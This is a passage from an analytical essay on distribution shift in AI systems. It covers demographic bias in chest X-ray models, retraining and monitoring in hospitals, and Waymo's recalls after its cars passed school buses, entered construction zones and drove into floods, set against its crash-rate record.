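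Models whose internal features held less demographic information were often fairer in the new settings. This gives some support for removing a cue from the features rather than adjusting a model until its results look fair on the current patients. Removing the cue is a step towards a deeper method, though a person still had to name it. *Drop the shortcuts* reports that a simpler repair, training on altered copies of the images, also improved fairness and made race and other demographic traits harder for a model to detect.

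Broader training has not solved the problem so far. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, from March 2025, tested a leading model on five public collections of chest X-rays from several countries. The model missed disease more often in female, younger and Black patients, and the gaps between groups were larger than in diagnoses by board-certified radiologists.

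### Retraining and monitoring on site

A hospital can instead train a model on its own patients. *The Case for Local AI Development* (February 2026) argues for doing this when screening former miners in southern Africa for tuberculosis and silicosis, a lung disease caused by dust. This approach matches the training data more closely to the patients but still trains the model with ERM.

Even a local model can need repair. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, trained a COVID-19 model that scored an AUC of 0.76 on its original test patients. It scored 0.67 on a second set from the same institution, whose collection period ran eleven months longer. Such a drop may reflect a real change, or the first score may have been lucky. Shenouda and colleagues also redrew the training set 200 times, which helps to distinguish these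 explanations by measuring how much the score depends on which patients the set includes.

Failures can take a long time to notice when a disease is rare. The Indiana collection had 3,807 images but only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the 95% confidence interval for the pooled model's AUC was wide, from 0.745 to 0.885. With so few cases, a fall of 0.09, as in the COVID-19 model, could easily go undetected.

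None of these studies tested a causal or invariance method in routine patient care, so the evidence for using deeper methods in hospitals still comes from stored images.

### Why Waymo's cars passed school buses

The school-bus failures at Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, are much better documented. American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. According to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around such a bus in September 2025. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, opened an investigation the next month. By late November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 similar cases since the start of the school year.

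NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's account of the cause. The cars already had features for getting out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users would do, and deployed it widely in mid-September. This software could wrongly classify a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, causing the car to drive on while the stop arm was still out.

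On this account, the software update created a distribution shift inside the car. It changed the predictions that the features for clearing the way received, although those features and the buses had stayed the same.

Waymo's engineers found the fault in October. Between 5 and 17 November, they updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that waiting for a school bus took priority over clearing the way. The update also changed other aspects of how the cars behaved around school buses. Waymo knew of no collisions caused by the fault. It knew of 12 citations, all dated between 25 September and 14 November. It filed the recall on 10 December, after the cars had been updated.

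This fault probably does not explain every case. The first event Waymo traced to it was on 22 September, but the Austin district's count goes back to the first week of classes in August. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that the Atlanta schools' count goes back to May. If cars were already passing buses for other reasons, a repair aimed at the August release might not have stopped them.

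### Violations after the update

Waymo's chief safety officer claimed in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) that the November updates had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses. But School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the Austin district counted five violations after 5 November, although some of those cars may not yet have had the update. In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for four hours of tests, but two or three more violations followed.

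By mid-January, the total had reached 24, with the latest on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026). The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* reports that children were visible in seven of the first 22 recordings.

The district counted 19 violations in roughly 13 weeks of school up to 20 November, and five more in the next eight weeks, about three of which were holidays. The rate fell from about 1.5 to about one per school week, which could easily be chance. It is hard to say more about whether the update helped without knowing how often Waymo's cars met school buses in each period.

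The district had issued more than 7,000 violations to all vehicles. An assistant chief of its police noted that about 98% of those who received a violation in the first semester did not receive a second. Comparing Waymo with individual drivers in this way is unfair to the company, because one person meets few school buses, while Waymo's whole fleet counts as a single offender.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal accident investigator, looked into the January case. According to its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up pupils. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.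 Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

In this case the car had stopped correctly, and the mistake came from the human assistant who was supposed to help with uncertain cases. More training pictures of school buses or a deeper training method might have made the car certain enough not to ask, but neither would have corrected the assistant. A more direct repair would have been a rule requiring the car to keep waiting whenever it detects flashing lights, whatever the assistant answers.

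In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had fixed the problem. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said every car had the repair. The November update was therefore not enough, though it may not have made things worse, since reporters and regulators were by then looking for such incidents.

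Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. Later changes may therefore have worked better than the first one. But that period includes the summer holidays, and some violations may have gone uncited, especially in cities without cameras on their buses.

### Construction zones and floods

Waymo's cars, like KataGo, failed again after a repair, though no adversary was involved. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones on freeways. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars detected and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where work was under way, a situation the April repair had evidently not covered. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says that the software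 had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again and began a software update in June. The new software recognises construction zones better and gives them more priority over other hazards. It also slows the car when it may be in such a zone. The car doesn't need to be certain, so this could help with layouts that nobody has listed. The update is still a patch for one type of hazard, but it covers more cases of that hazard than the April repair did.

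Waymo first tried to avoid the shift caused by floods. On 20 April, an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and carried on. The same day, Waymo stopped its cars from driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes this as an interim remedy while Waymo worked on a final one. A hospital can't turn patients away the way a taxi company can suspend service in a storm, but it can stop using the model on patients whose X-rays look unfamiliar.

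### A good crash record with known gaps

Despite these failures, Waymo's cars appear to crash much less often than human drivers. Waymo's published comparison covers about 271 million driverless miles through June 2026. It reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries, and 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The 95% reduction amounts to 55 fewer crashes, or about three instead of about 58.

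These are the company's own figures, but other evidence supports them. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Property-damage claims were 88% lower and injury claims 92% lower than for human drivers in general. Compared with people driving recent cars with driver-assistance systems, they were 86% and 90% lower. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for all companies that report driverless crashes to the regulator. Its results are consistent with earlier research that found especially large reductions in Waymo's crashes at intersections, although the mix of crash types doesn't show how often cars crash.

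This is good evidence that broad data and continual repair can produce a usable system, at least in the areas where Waymo chooses to operate. It is weaker evidence about training, because the cars also depend on maps, several kinds of sensor, written rules and remote staff, and we cannot tell from the comparison how much each contributes.

Crash rates also leave out cases where a car illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone. Waymo's overall record could therefore remain excellent while its cars kept making this mistake, much as a medical model can have high average accuracy but fail for one group of patients. Most such passes do no harm, but one could kill a child, so the argument that continual repair is enough when errors have minor consequences does not clearly apply.

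### Missing comparisons

Failures are also much easier to find in some places than in others. All 519 of Austin's school buses carry cameras, so the district can record violations that would go unnoticed elsewhere. Press reports and recall documents probably make patches look less successful than they are, because violations after a repair make the news while successful repairs attract little attention. Waymo's safety pages may have the opposite bias, since the company has an interest in presenting its record well. Published hospital studies may overrepresent failures, because a model that works equally well everywhere makes a less interesting paper.

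Field records can show whether a repair lasted, as the Austin violations did for Waymo's November update. But none of these records includes a similar system trained with a causal or invariance method, so we can't tell from them whether such a method would have lasted longer. Waymo rolled out the update gradually, so for twelve days some cars had it and others didn't, but that period was too short and had too few violations to measure even the patch's effect.

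Waymo compared its car with a simulated human driver after the car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026, causing minor injuries. Blad reports that, according to the company, the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact, while an attentive human driver in its model would have hit her at about 14 mph. Engineers could use similar simulations to compare training methods, by replaying recorded school-bus encounters to two versions of the software that differ only in how they were trained. A fair test would be easier to arrange in hospitals, where two models could analyze the same new X-rays for a year without doctors seeing the results. Researchers could then compare both models' results with the final diagnoses.
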